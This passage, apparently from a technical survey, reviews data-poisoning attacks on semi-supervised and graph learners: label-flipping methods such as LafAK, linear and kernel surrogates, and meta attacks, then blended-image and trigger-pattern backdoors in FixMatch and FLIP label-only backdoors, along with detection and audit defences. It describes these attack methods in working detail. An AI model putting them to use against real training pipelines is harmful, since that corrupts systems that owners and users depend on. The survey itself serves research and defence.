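Label spreading also multiplies influence by $\alpha$ for every link along a route. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, each extra link cuts the influence to a tenth, so a distant label has much less influence than a directly linked one. This could limit how far a wrong label spreads. It should also make direct influence a better approximation, but the correlations fell, so MIR probably fitted less well mainly because of the different weighting.

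An attacker who expected label spreading could adapt the attack to it, because the influence of each label in label spreading is also an entry in a fixed matrix. Franci and colleagues did not test flips chosen using that matrix, and label spreading might have held up less well against them.

### Later attacks based on influence

Later researchers have used "influence" to mean several different things. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists influence-based attacks separately from label flipping and cites Koh and Liang (2017) as its example. Koh and Liang used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Influence functions work for many kinds of model, but they require a trained model, whereas MIR requires only similarities.

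*GAIM* (2024) is closer in method. It scores each node of a graph by how much modifying it would cause its neighbours to be misclassified, and it estimates the scores on a simplified, linear graph neural network. But the attacker modifies the nodes, not the given labels. *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* includes a label-flipping attack that ranks nodes to choose which labels to flip, but it suggests ranking them by number of links, a cruder measure than MIR. Liu and colleagues had found that a similar ranking worked poorly against label propagation.

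None of these has displaced MIR as a way to attack label propagation, because none competes with it on that task. MIR has also not become a standard test for graph neural networks, which most later attacks target. For example, Bissessur and colleagues tested their 2026 defence against three label-flipping attacks, all of which use a simplified model of the network to choose which labels to flip.

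## How are labels chosen when the learner is a graph neural network?

With label propagation, an attacker can compute the effect of any flip from a fixed table of influences. A graph neural network has no such table. The standard two-layer graph convolutional network computes its class probabilities as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X \theta_1)\,\theta_2\big).$$

Here $X$ holds the nodes' features, and multiplying by $\hat{A}$ averages each node's features with its neighbours'. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The given labels affect the predictions only through the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which training finds in many small steps. No formula gives the final weights for a particular list of labels, so an attacker has to train a new network to find the exact effect of a set of label flips.

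In Lingam and colleagues' tests on Cora-ML, one choice of hyperparameters took about 10 seconds to evaluate on a fast graphics processor. At that speed, a greedy search for seven flips among 140 labels and seven classes would need 5,754 runs, or about 16 hours. The answer would still be uncertain, because the defender may choose different hyperparameters, and because networks that start from different random weights give slightly different predictions, which can hide the effect of a single flip. Most published attacks therefore use a surrogate that the attacker can solve without training.

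### LafAK: a network reduced to linear regression

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial label-flipping attack and defense for graph neural networks*, introduced LafAK as part of what they call the first study of such attacks on graph neural networks. They simplify the network in two ways. They remove ReLU, so that the two layers collapse into one set of weights applied to the averaged features $Z = \hat{A}^2 X$. They also replace the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, with squared error. Training then becomes linear regression, which has an exact solution:

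$$\theta^* = (Z_l^\top Z_l + \lambda I)^{-1} Z_l^\top y_l$$

The subscript $l$ picks out the labelled nodes, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. The predictions for the unlabelled nodes are

$$f_u = Z_u \theta^* = Q\, y_l, \qquad Q = Z_u (Z_l^\top Z_l + \lambda I)^{-1} Z_l^\top.$$

The surrogate therefore has a fixed table, $Q$, which depends on the features and links but not on the labels. $Q$ plays the same role as $K$ in label propagation, but its entries aren't probabilities, because they can be negative and needn't add up to 1. When an entry is negative, the label pushes the prediction away from its own class.

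The attacker's problem is the same as in label propagation, with $Q$ in place of $K$. LafAK adjusts flip probabilities and then flips the labels with the highest ones, much like the probabilistic solver of Liu and colleagues (2019).

Mengmei Zhang (2021), in *图神经网络的对抗标签翻转攻击与防御*, a Chinese-language explanation of the paper, describes an attack on Polblogs, a network of 1,490 political blogs, 40 of which have a party label. Flipping four of those labels with LafAK cut the graph neural network's accuracy by about 29 per cent, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent for four random flips. The attack was almost as effective when it used the graph neural network's predictions instead of the other blogs' true labels. Flips chosen with this surrogate also harmed two other types of graph neural network.

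Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of LafAK that used the solution of label propagation instead of the simplified network, and it did less damage. This suggests that the attack works better when the surrogate is closer to the real learner. The simplified network is still a rough approximation, because the real network has ReLU and trains with cross-entropy. The best flip under $Q$ may therefore not be the best one against the real network.

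LafAK flips labels only between the two most common classes, so it runs out of labels to flip when the budget is large. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to overfitting, because networks trained on flipped labels still fitted their training labels about as well as before. They based their proposed defence on this explanation.

### Attacking label propagation in place of the network

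Liu, Huang and Yi choose labels without using the neural network. They rely on a 2021 result by Dong and colleagues about "decoupled" graph networks, which first compute scores from each node's own features and then average those scores over the links. Training such a network is essentially equivalent to spreading the given labels over the graph to produce pseudo-labels and then training an ordinary neural network on them. An attack on the spreading step therefore corrupts the labels used to train the network. The standard graph convolutional network isn't decoupled, so the result only makes the attack plausible against it.

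The attacker looks for poisoned labels $y'$ that move the propagated labels as far as possible from the correct ones, with a penalty for each flip:

$$\max_{y'}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert P y' - \hat{y}_u \rVert_2^2 - \lambda \lVert y' - y_l \rVert_0$$

The matrix $P$ spreads the labels, $\hat{y}_u$ is either the true labels of the unlabelled nodes or a prediction of them, and the last term counts the flips. Liu, Huang and Yi test three choices of $P$. The first is label propagation's $K$, which needs only the features. The second averages labels over a fixed number of steps along the links, and the third averages them over all distances, with less weight on distant nodes.

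The attack then computes the gradient of the first term with respect to each given label, picks the $k$ labels with the largest gradients and changes them all to the highest-numbered class. It repeats the selection starting from the poisoned labels, and Liu, Huang and Yi recommend two rounds. The second round may be essential. If the attacker uses the same matrix to predict $\hat{y}_u$ and doesn't round the results to whole classes, $P y_l$ equals $\hat{y}_u$ on the clean labels, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the first round's choice is arbitrary.

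The objective also has a problem with more than two classes, because it treats the class numbers as quantities. Suppose class 0 is biology, class 1 is physics and class 2 is law. A paper influenced equally by biology and law labels gets an average of 1, which is the number for physics. Renumbering the classes could therefore change which labels the attack selects. The attack also wastes part of its budget whenever it selects a label that already belongs to the highest-numbered class.

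Liu, Huang and Yi found that the attack damaged a graph convolutional network about as much as LafAK did, and that it transferred to several other networks. Of the networks they compared, the simplified, linear one was the easiest to poison, even though it was about as accurate as the others on clean data. The attack was stronger and steadier with predicted labels than with true ones, which is odd, since an attacker who knows the true labels should do at least as well. One explanation is that the attack's objective is only loosely related to the number of mistakes the network makes.

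### Why the new class matters as well as the node

With more than two classes, an attacker can waste a flip by choosing the new class poorly. Suppose ten unlabelled nodes all belong to class A. On each node, three A labels have an influence of 0.2 each, one B label has 0.3 and one C label has 0.1.

| Change | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
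| One A label becomes B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | B |
| One A label becomes C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | A |
| Two A labels become C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | C |

Changing one label to B causes ten mistakes, but changing it to C causes none. The attacker would need a second flip to get the same result with C.

Lingam and colleagues extended the linear surrogate to handle this choice. They write each label as a row of zeros with a 1 for its class, and collect the rows in a table $H$. The surrogate's scores for the unlabelled nodes are then $QH$, with one column per class. Their attack minimises the sum of the surrogate's scores for the unlabelled nodes' true classes.

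Because this total is linear in $H$, every flip has a fixed effect on it, whatever else the attacker flips. If label $j$ changes from class $p$ to class $q$, the total changes by

$$\sum_{i \text{ in class } q} Q_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{i \text{ in class } p} Q_{ij}.$$

The attacker wants this number to be as negative as possible. The best flips therefore take labels that strongly support many nodes of their own class and change them to a class whose nodes they hardly affect. Lingam and colleagues prove that a standard linear-programming solver finds the best set of flips exactly, without rounding any fractional flips. An attacker who fixes the new classes beforehand doesn't need a solver and can compute this number for each label, then flip the labels with the lowest values.

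The exact solution can miss the most damaging flip because its objective uses the nodes' scores instead of their predicted classes. In the example above, changing an A label to B or to C lowers the ten nodes' scores for A by the same amount, so both flips have the same objective value, even though one causes ten mistakes and the other causes none. If the label also had some influence on nodes that truly belong to B, changing it to C would even give a better objective value, because a new B label would help those nodes. Lingam and colleagues describe an alternative that uses the predicted classes, but it needs many extra yes-or-no variables and scales less well. Another version of their attack avoids the problem by always changing the label to the wrong class with the highest probability under a clean model.

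### The neural tangent kernel

Removing ReLU changes what the network can learn. Lingam and colleagues' second surrogate keeps ReLU but assumes an extremely wide network, with a very large number of units in each layer.

To see why width helps, consider one training step on labelled node $i$. In the simplified network discussed earlier, the step changed the score of node $v$ in proportion to $h_v \cdot h_i$, the similarity of their averaged features. For a general network, the corresponding measure is

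$$k(v,i) = \nabla_\theta f(v) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(i),$$

where $\nabla_\theta f(v)$ lists how much the score of node $v$ would change if each weight increased slightly. If the same weights affect both nodes in the same way, $k(v,i)$ is large, and training on one node also changes the prediction for the other. This measure is the neural tangent kernel.

In a network of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training because the weights change. In a very wide network, the work is divided among so many weights that each one barely moves, and the kernel stays almost constant. Training with squared error then gives the same result as kernel regression, a method that predicts from the similarities between examples and has an exact solution. Leaving aside the network's output before training, it is

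$$f_u = k_{ul}\,(k_{ll} + \lambda I)^{-1}\, y_l.$$

The first factor contains the similarities between unlabelled and labelled nodes. The inverse corrects for overlap, so that two nearly identical labelled nodes don't count twice. The predictions are again a fixed table multiplied by the given labels, so the attacker can compute the effect of a flip without training anything. Lingam and colleagues vary this slightly by using each node's row of similarities as its features in the same linear regression as before. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) instead uses the kernel to prove predictions safe from flips.

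The networks that Lingam and colleagues attacked had 64 hidden units, far from infinite width, and were trained with cross-entropy. The kernel also needs an entry for every pair of nodes, or about 29 billion for a graph of 169,000 nodes. The attack that used the cruder network without ReLU as its surrogate was the strongest on average, ahead of the one that used the kernel.

### Following the real network's training

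A third approach from the same paper, which Lingam and colleagues call a meta attack, uses the real network. The attacker trains it for a few steps, calculates how a small change in each label would have altered the result, adjusts the labels and starts again. Like the probabilistic solver, the attack uses random draws to turn adjustable probabilities into definite flips. It also limits the number of flips in each round.

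Label attacks fitted to the real network did worse on average than those based on a surrogate, even though they don't depend on a simplified model. In earlier research on attacks that change features or links, methods fitted to the real network had done better. Lingam and colleagues attribute the weaker result here partly to the difficulty of the optimisation, whereas they could solve the linear surrogate exactly. The attack also followed only the first 15 steps of training, while the defender's network could train for up to 1,000, so the flips that do the most harm after 15 steps may not do the most harm at the end.

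### Why do two-class flips often do more damage?

Lingam and colleagues give evidence that their multi-class attacks often do less damage than the two-class versions because they adapt too closely to the surrogate.

One experiment compared two models trained on Cora-ML after each version of the attack. One model was trained with squared error, as the surrogate is, and the other with cross-entropy, as a real user would train it. At a budget of 30 per cent, the cross-entropy model was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than the squared-error model after the multi-class attack, but 2.2 points less accurate after the two-class attack.

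The choice of hyperparameters had a similar effect. Against a network with default settings, the multi-class attack was stronger at budgets from 5 to 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, accuracy was 54.8 per cent under the multi-class attack and 60.1 per cent under the two-class attack. Once the defender tuned the network, the two-class attack was stronger. The linear objective cannot distinguish a useful new class from a useless one, which may also contribute, but Lingam and colleagues didn't test this.

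For random flips, they prove that the most effective attack changes labels to a single wrong class. Suppose all the labels of one class are equally likely to be flipped. If every flip goes to the same wrong class, the correct label stops being the most common once more than half have changed, whereas spreading the flips evenly over six wrong classes requires changing more than six sevenths. The proof doesn't cover carefully chosen flips, and the advantage of two-class attacks may not be general. In tests by Bissessur and colleagues on undefended networks, a multi-class attack did more damage than a two-class kernel attack on Cora-ML at budgets of 20 and 30 per cent, but less on Citeseer and PubMed, two other citation networks.

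### What was wrong with the earlier tests?

Lingam and colleagues found six faults in how researchers had measured these attacks. Some made the attacks look stronger than they were, and others made them look weaker.

| Fault | Effect on the measured damage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many more validation labels than training labels | Probably too low, because the network is tuned more reliably than is realistic | Make the two sets equal in size |
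| No report of how results vary between splits of the data | Chance differences can look real | Report the average and spread over ten splits |
| Tests only on undefended networks | Too high for a user who has a defence | Include networks designed for wrong labels |
| The same number of labels for every class | Too high, by up to 17 points for some attacks | Choose the labelled nodes at random |
| Default hyperparameters | Too high | Let the defender try 20 settings |
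| No flips among the validation labels | Too low | Let the attacker flip both sets |

The fourth fault had the largest effect on average. In most real graphs a few classes are much more common than the rest, and random sampling gives those classes more labels. When researchers give every class the same number of labels, the two common classes targeted by LafAK get fewer than they would under random sampling, so each flip does more harm. Attacks that flipped labels at random, or on the nodes with the most links, were less sensitive to how researchers chose the labels.

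Default hyperparameters are a problem because they were chosen for clean data. A defender who sees poor accuracy would naturally try other settings, which takes only a few minutes on a graph the size of Cora-ML. At budgets of 5 and 15 per cent, the attack by Liu, Huang and Yi did no more damage to a tuned graph convolutional network on Cora-ML than random label flips did.

A defender with clean validation labels could train on those alone. When Lingam and colleagues did so with 20 clean labels per class, the network was 85 per cent accurate on Cora-ML, 76 per cent on Citeseer and 82 per cent on PubMed, and flipping other labels could not affect it.

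Together, the remedies reduced LafAK's measured damage on Cora-ML by about 9 points, averaged over several networks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2023), a shorter version of the critique, had reported differences of up to 19 points on the same graph. On Citeseer and PubMed, however, some of the new tests were slightly more favourable to LafAK than the old ones.

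The remedies also changed which attack looked strongest. With the old method, at a budget of 5 per cent on Cora-ML, the meta attack was the strongest of the three, reducing accuracy to 61.8 per cent, compared with 66.4 for LafAK and 66.8 for the two-class linear attack. With the new method, it was the weakest, leaving accuracy at 79.8 per cent, compared with 76.4 for LafAK and 76.6 for the two-class linear attack.

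### Which attacks held up?

The table shows percentage accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean more damage. CoraFull is a citation network with 70 classes and 1,400 training labels. OGBN-ArXiv is a much larger one, with 169,343 papers, 40 classes and 90,941 training labels. In the last row, the CoraFull figure is for a version of the linear attack that pairs classes of similar frequency and flips labels within each pair.

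| Attack | Cora-ML, 5% | Cora-ML, 30% | CoraFull, 5% | CoraFull, 30% | OGBN-ArXiv, 1% | OGBN-ArXiv, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | – | – | 57.0 | 51.3 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Nodes with the most links | – | – | 55.7 | 48.6 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| Liu and colleagues' probabilistic solver, 2019 | 80.5 | 57.6 | 57.4 | 49.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| Liu, Huang and Yi, 2022 | – | – | 56.2 | 31.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
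| LafAK, 2020 | 76.4 | 52.8 | – | – | too slow | too slow |
| Lingam and colleagues' linear attack, 2024 | 76.6 | 47.5 | 56.0 | 27.9 | 64.3 | 48.2 |

The linear attack is the best overall, but its lead depends on the budget. On Cora-ML, it was no better than LafAK at 5 per cent, where the difference was far smaller than the variation between splits, but it led by 4.5 points at 10 per cent and 7.7 points at 15 per cent. On CoraFull, flipping the labels of the most connected nodes did slightly more damage at 5 per cent than any of the optimised attacks. Small budgets are more realistic, but the claim that the new attacks are much stronger applies mainly to attackers who can flip a large share of the labels.

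Liu, Huang and Yi's attack gave the most uneven results. It was no better than random flips on OGBN-ArXiv, but it came close to the linear attack on CoraFull with a 30 per cent budget. At that budget it assigns up to 420 of the 1,400 training labels to a single class, although the average class has only 20. The network may then predict that class far too often, whichever nodes the attacker chooses.

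On OGBN-ArXiv, the linear attack wasn't the strongest at every budget. At a budget of 3 per cent, accuracy was 60.6 per cent under the 2019 solver and 62.2 per cent under the linear attack. These figures come from a single split. More than half the papers in this graph have training labels, so it is also a poor example of learning with few labels.

Lingam and colleagues also tested Liu, Huang and Yi's claim that an attacker doesn't need the links. They gave the linear attack only the features, and it built a graph by connecting each node to the 20 most similar ones. On Cora-ML, accuracy after the attack was 78.0 per cent at a 5 per cent budget, compared with 76.6 when the attacker knew the real links. At a 15 per cent budget, the figures were 67.8 and 59.8. The attack can therefore do serious damage without the links, but it loses a good part of its effect at medium budgets. Replacing the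 true labels of the unlabelled nodes with predictions made almost no difference.

Lingam and colleagues' retest didn't include the other ways to flip labels that Wu, Liu and Yu (2021) had proposed in *Label flipping adversarial attack on graph neural network*.

### Do the flipped labels stand out from their neighbours?

In a graph with homophily, a flipped label usually differs from the classes of the node's neighbours. Lingam and colleagues argue that this mismatch doesn't help the defender much. With their linear attack at a budget of 30 per cent, the share of links joining nodes with the same label fell only from 0.82 to 0.77 on Cora-ML, and from 0.84 to 0.83 on PubMed. A defender doesn't know the original share, which varies a good deal between clean graphs.

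However, the flipped labels probably do differ from their neighbours' labels, but there are too few of them to change this average much. Only 280 of Cora-ML's 2,810 nodes have training or validation labels, so flipping 30 per cent of those labels affects 84 nodes, or 3 per cent of the graph. If these nodes have an average number of links, they are involved in about 6 per cent of all links. Even if every flipped label disagreed with all its neighbours, the average would fall by only about 0.05, which is the fall that Lingam and colleagues measured.

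Some flips leave local agreement intact or even improve it. For example, if a machine-learning paper about proteins mostly cites biology papers, changing its label to "biology" makes it match its neighbours. An attacker could also flip several linked nodes to the same wrong class, so that they agree with one another. The linear attack doesn't favour either kind of flip. It favours labels that strongly support their own class and have little influence on the new one, and these usually belong to nodes among others of their own class. Flipping a label on the border between two classes helps the attacker less, because the new class would be right for some of the nodes it influences. The objectives of LafAK and of Liu, Huang and Yi's attack don't reward flips for agreeing with neighbouring labels either.

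A defender still can't simply compare each node's label with its neighbours' labels. If a tenth of the nodes are labelled, a node with six links has on average fewer than one labelled neighbour. The comparison therefore has to rely on predictions for the unlabelled neighbours, which the flipped labels may already have distorted. Where homophily is low, linked nodes often belong to different classes even without an attack, and Bissessur and colleagues' defence, which looks for disagreement between neighbours, helped less on such a graph.

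## What happens in learners that train on their own guessed labels?

In methods such as FixMatch, a wrong label can spread through the pseudo-labels. Researchers have studied how pseudo-labels spread from correct labels and from tampered photographs, but have hardly studied how they spread from flipped labels. Predictions about the effect of a flipped label are therefore based mainly on how the method works.

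### One training round

In each round, FixMatch takes a batch of labelled photographs, on which it trains in the ordinary way, and a larger batch of unlabelled ones. As described earlier, it guesses a class $y_i^*$ from a light copy of each unlabelled photograph $u_i$ and, if it is confident enough, trains on a strongly altered copy, $T_s(u_i)$. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, write the loss on the unlabelled batch as

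$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_i m_i\, H\big(y_i^*,\, f_\theta(T_s(u_i))\big).$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the network's confidence in its guess is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. $H$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the guessed class on the strong copy. Suppose the network is 97 per cent sure that the light copy shows a cat, but only 60 per cent sure about the strong copy. The photograph counts, its loss is 0.51, and training raises the 60 per cent. Once the strong copy also reaches 97 per cent, the loss is 0.03 and further training on the photograph changes the network little.

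Each time FixMatch draws a photograph, it guesses the label again with its current weights, so the pseudo-label can change from "cat" to "dog" and back during training.

### Following a wrong label through the rounds

Suppose the learner has 40 labelled photographs, four for each of ten classes, and an attacker changes the label on one cat photograph to "dog". If each training round takes 64 labelled photographs and 448 unlabelled ones from a set of 50,000, the network sees each labelled photograph about 180 times as often as each unlabelled one.

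*An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (2022) lists this repetition among the usual ways to limit confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) defines that bias as overfitting to the network's own wrong guesses, and explains that repeating labelled examples keeps reinforcing the correct labels. This explanation assumes that the given labels are correct. The network would see the flipped cat as often as the others, so repetition would probably reinforce the error.

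The flipped label can lead to wrong pseudo-labels on similar photographs, which then reinforce the error. The three correct cat labels spread in the same way, so when an unlabelled cat resembles both the flipped cat and a correctly labelled one, the two labels pull the model's prediction towards different classes. If neither class reaches 95 per cent, FixMatch leaves that cat out.

A flip should therefore do the most harm when the photograph has many close matches in the unlabelled set and no correctly labelled cat nearby. If there are correctly labelled cats nearby, the photographs around the flipped one may soon get the pseudo-label "cat", and the network can then fit the wrong label only as an exception for that one photograph. Unlike label spreading, FixMatch never replaces a given label.

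Early mistakes probably matter more than late ones. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) tested FlexMatch, a relative of FixMatch that adjusts the threshold for each class during training. Extra pseudo-labels improved the result more when the learner received them early in training. As the number of given labels fell, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels dropped abruptly rather than in proportion. None of the given labels were poisoned, but flipping a label removes a correct one and adds a wrong one, so it should do the most harm when labels are already scarce.

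A stricter confidence threshold gives only limited protection, because it keeps out guesses that the network is unsure of, and a network that has thoroughly learned a wrong label is confident in it. *Barely-Supervised Learning* (2021) also describes a trade-off in FixMatch between using more of the unlabelled photographs and keeping the pseudo-labels accurate.

### Has anyone tested flipped labels on these learners?

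A limited search found no experiment that gave a deep semi-supervised learner wrong labels, whether random or chosen by an attacker. Connor and Emanuele list two earlier label attacks, both on graph-based learners. One is the 2019 attack by Liu and colleagues, who left deep learners for future work.

Random errors would not represent an attacker's chosen flips well. If four of the 40 labels are wrong at random, the chance that any class loses three or more of its four correct labels is only about 1.6 per cent. An attacker with the same four flips can relabel every cat as a dog. The network would then have no example labelled "cat" and would misclassify practically every cat, or about a tenth of all the photographs. A reviewer who looked at the 40 labels would notice this at once, so a careful attacker would want a subtler attack.

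Finding the subtler flips would take a lot of computation. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, reports that one run of FixMatch on CIFAR-10 takes 20 hours on a graphics processor. With 40 labels and nine wrong classes for each, there are 360 possible single flips, and testing them all would take one processor 300 days. Even then, the results would be uncertain because runs differ by chance. An attacker could instead choose flips using a surrogate, such as label propagation on features from an existing image network, but nobody seems to have checked whether those flips would harm FixMatch.

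### Misleading the learner with unlabelled photographs

Carlini's attack adds photographs to the unlabelled set to make the trained network misclassify one chosen test image. It does not change the given labels.

Suppose the attacker wants a particular truck to pass for a bird. The attacker picks a photograph $x'$ that the learner has correctly labelled "bird", and blends it pixel by pixel with the truck $x^*$:

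$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the blends form a path from the bird to the truck. On CIFAR-10, about 50 blends are enough, or 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled set. The network soon learns the labelled bird and becomes confident that the nearest blend is a bird too. Training on that guess makes it confident about the next blend, and so on until it reaches the truck. In one run that Carlini followed, the network had learned the bird after ten passes through the data and began to misclassify the target image after about 80. The path works like the chain of links from label a in the earlier label propagation example, except that the attacker builds it.

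The blends must be close enough together for the guessed label to spread from one to the next. The best of 11 spacings, which placed blends three times as densely near the bird as near the truck, succeeded in seven of eight trials. Even spacing succeeded in four. A spacing with too few blends near the truck failed every time because the label spread only about nine tenths of the way.

The next table shows how many of eight attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 when the attacker added 0.1 per cent. The MixMatch and UDA methods also train on guessed labels.

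| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| UDA | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With eight trials, the difference between seven successes and five could easily be chance. A comparison of seven methods, each with 250 labels and 0.2 per cent of added images, gives better evidence that more accurate methods are easier to attack. The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against the three most accurate methods, but rarely against four older ones that classified only about 60 per cent of the test photographs correctly. When Carlini weakened the three best methods by using a smaller network and less training, the attack succeeded less often against them.

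He attributes this to better methods extracting more meaning from unlabelled data. A learner that is good at passing a label from one photograph to a similar one will also pass it along the attacker's path. He acknowledges that he may have unintentionally designed the attack to suit the newer methods. Higher accuracy doesn't always make a learner easier to attack. More given labels also improve accuracy, but MixMatch and UDA became harder to attack with 4,000 of them. A learner with more given labels relies less on its guesses.

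The attacker described so far knows at least one labelled photograph. Without that knowledge, the attack needed to poison up to 1 per cent of the unlabelled set. The network misclassified the target in every trial, but assigned it the class that the attacker wanted only about half the time.

### Planting a backdoor through unlabelled photographs

Connor and Emanuele planted backdoors in FixMatch by adding a pattern to the corners of 500 unlabelled photographs of one class (1 per cent of CIFAR-10). The attacker can't label these photographs, so the network has to guess the attacker's class. If it does, it may learn to associate the pattern with that class. The attack succeeds on a test photograph when adding the pattern makes the network choose that class.

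With otherwise unaltered photographs, the backdoor worked on an average of 73.7 per cent of test photographs from other classes. When the attacker also distorted the 500 photographs moderately, this rose to 93.6 per cent, because the animals or vehicles were harder to recognise and the network relied more on the pattern. Strong distortion made the attack fail, because the network guessed many different classes for the distorted photographs. The pattern was therefore no longer linked to any one class, and the network learned to ignore it. Strong distortion did not cause this problem in supervised training, where every poisoned photograph keeps its original label.

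The experiments also show how quickly guesses can reinforce one another. The backdoor stayed weak for many rounds, then strengthened abruptly as almost all the poisoned photographs switched to the attacker's class, including some that the network had confidently placed in another class. A few confusing photographs among the 500 could strengthen the backdoor. In one test, replacing 25 of the 500 with strongly distorted ones helped the attack slightly, but replacing 125 made it fail.

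Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, needed fewer photographs. They laid a faint, repeating grid over each whole photograph, so that some of the pattern would remain if part of the picture was cropped or covered. Their attacker doesn't know any of the training data or the type of network, but knows the task and the learning method, and has to find pictures of the target class. Poisoning 0.1 or 0.2 per cent of the training data gave a success rate above 80 per cent in 14 of 18 combinations of method and data set, and between 50 and 57 per cent in the other four.

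Adding more poisoned photographs didn't always help the attack. Above a certain number, the network guessed other classes for some of them, which weakened the backdoor for the same reason that strong distortion did. The attack also tended to work less well when the network recognised the target class poorly. When the target was birds or cats, for instance, FixMatch assigned fewer of the poisoned photographs to that class. Both results fit Carlini's finding that an attacker benefits when the learner guesses well.

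### How do the two routes compare?

| | Flipping given labels | Adding or altering unlabelled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to supply or edit labels | A way to upload material that the learner collects |
| Amount changed | Two or three of 50 labels in the strongest test on label propagation; unknown for deep learners | About 50 of 50,000 photographs for one target; about 50 to 500 for a backdoor |
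| Goal in the tests | More mistakes overall | One chosen mistake, or a backdoor, with little effect on other photographs |
| Chance of detection | A person can check 40 labels in under an hour | People rarely look, but software can find some attacks |

Many more people can poison the unlabelled data than the labels, because anyone can upload photographs to a public site but few can edit the labels of a particular data set. Poisoning the unlabelled data also leaves accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged, so the owner has no obvious reason to suspect an attack. A successful indiscriminate label attack lowers that accuracy, which the owner can detect by testing the network on correctly labelled photographs.

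Discarding strange pictures takes less skill than labelling good ones, but reviewing the unlabelled set by hand would still remove much of the saving that makes semi-supervised learning attractive. Carlini also devised an automatic check that records how the network's prediction for each unlabelled photograph changes from one pass through the data to the next. The predictions for the attacker's blends depend on one another, so when one changes, those for neighbouring blends tend to change similarly one pass later. The prediction for an ordinary photograph depends on many others at once. When the attack had succeeded, the check separated all the blends from the ordinary photographs. It requires training the network twice, and Carlini expects later attacks to get around it.

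Backdoors may be harder to remove. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried five existing defences against their grid attack. The best one cut the attack's success rate against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 by 22 percentage points, but it still worked more than 60 per cent of the time. Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoor, but greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

### Can changed labels alone plant a backdoor?

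To plant a backdoor in supervised training, an attacker normally adds a pattern to some training images and relabels them, so that the network connects the pattern with the new label. FLIP, the method introduced in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), plants the backdoor by changing only the labels.

The attacker first trains a private network, called the expert, on images that do carry the pattern, and saves its weights as training proceeds. The attacker then looks for labels that would make clean images train a network in the same direction. Starting from saved weights $\theta_k$, one training step on the expert's images leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. A step from the same weights on clean images with adjustable labels leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce

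$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}.$$

If this were zero at every step, training on the clean images would produce exactly the expert's network, including its backdoor. Matching single steps also means the attacker doesn't have to calculate how each label affects the whole of training. The adjusted labels are mixtures of classes, so the attacker then picks the images whose mixtures lean most strongly towards a wrong class and changes their labels to that class.

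In the main test, the backdoor made a network mistake trucks for deer when a faint wave pattern covered the image. Flipping 300 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels made it work on 55 per cent of trucks. Flipping 1,000 raised that to 99.4 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.4 to 90.7 per cent. When the pattern was three altered pixels instead, even 1,500 flips gave a success rate of only 30 per cent. The attack was also weaker when the attacker knew only part of the training set, as a group of crowd workers might.

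Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on supervised training and on distillation, in which one network learns from labels that another network supplies. Distillation resembles training on pseudo-labels, but the attacker controls the network that supplies the labels, whereas FixMatch generates its own. With only 40 or 250 given labels, an attacker can't flip 1,000, and two per cent of 250 is five. The unlabelled photographs might spread the effect of those five flips or suppress it, and the supervised results don't show which.

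### Auditing labels for a hidden backdoor

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (October 2026), Dey and Islam looked for FLIP's wrong labels before training. They used DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, to turn each training image into a list of numbers. For each class they computed the average list, leaving out the fifth of its images that fitted worst. They then deleted images that were closer to another class's average than to their own class's, and trained a new network on the rest.

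The attacker flipped 1,500 labels, or 3 per cent. The table shows the percentage of images with the pattern that the network wrongly assigned to the attacker's class.

| Intended mistake | Without the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Truck as deer | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| Car as truck | 99.4 | 24.6 |
| Cat as dog | 94.4 | 24.4 |
| Dog as cat | 94.7 | 24.3 |

The audit removed the first backdoor by deleting about 6 per cent of the training images. Some of the remaining mistakes in the last row are unrelated to the attack, since a network trained on correct labels also mistook 6 per cent of these dogs for cats. A plausible reason for the difference between the rows is that no truck in the training set could be labelled "deer" without standing out from its neighbours, while 265 dogs could be labelled "cat" without standing out. This explanation rests on a single case, because Dey and Islam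 trained networks for only one pair of classes with no such inconspicuous images.

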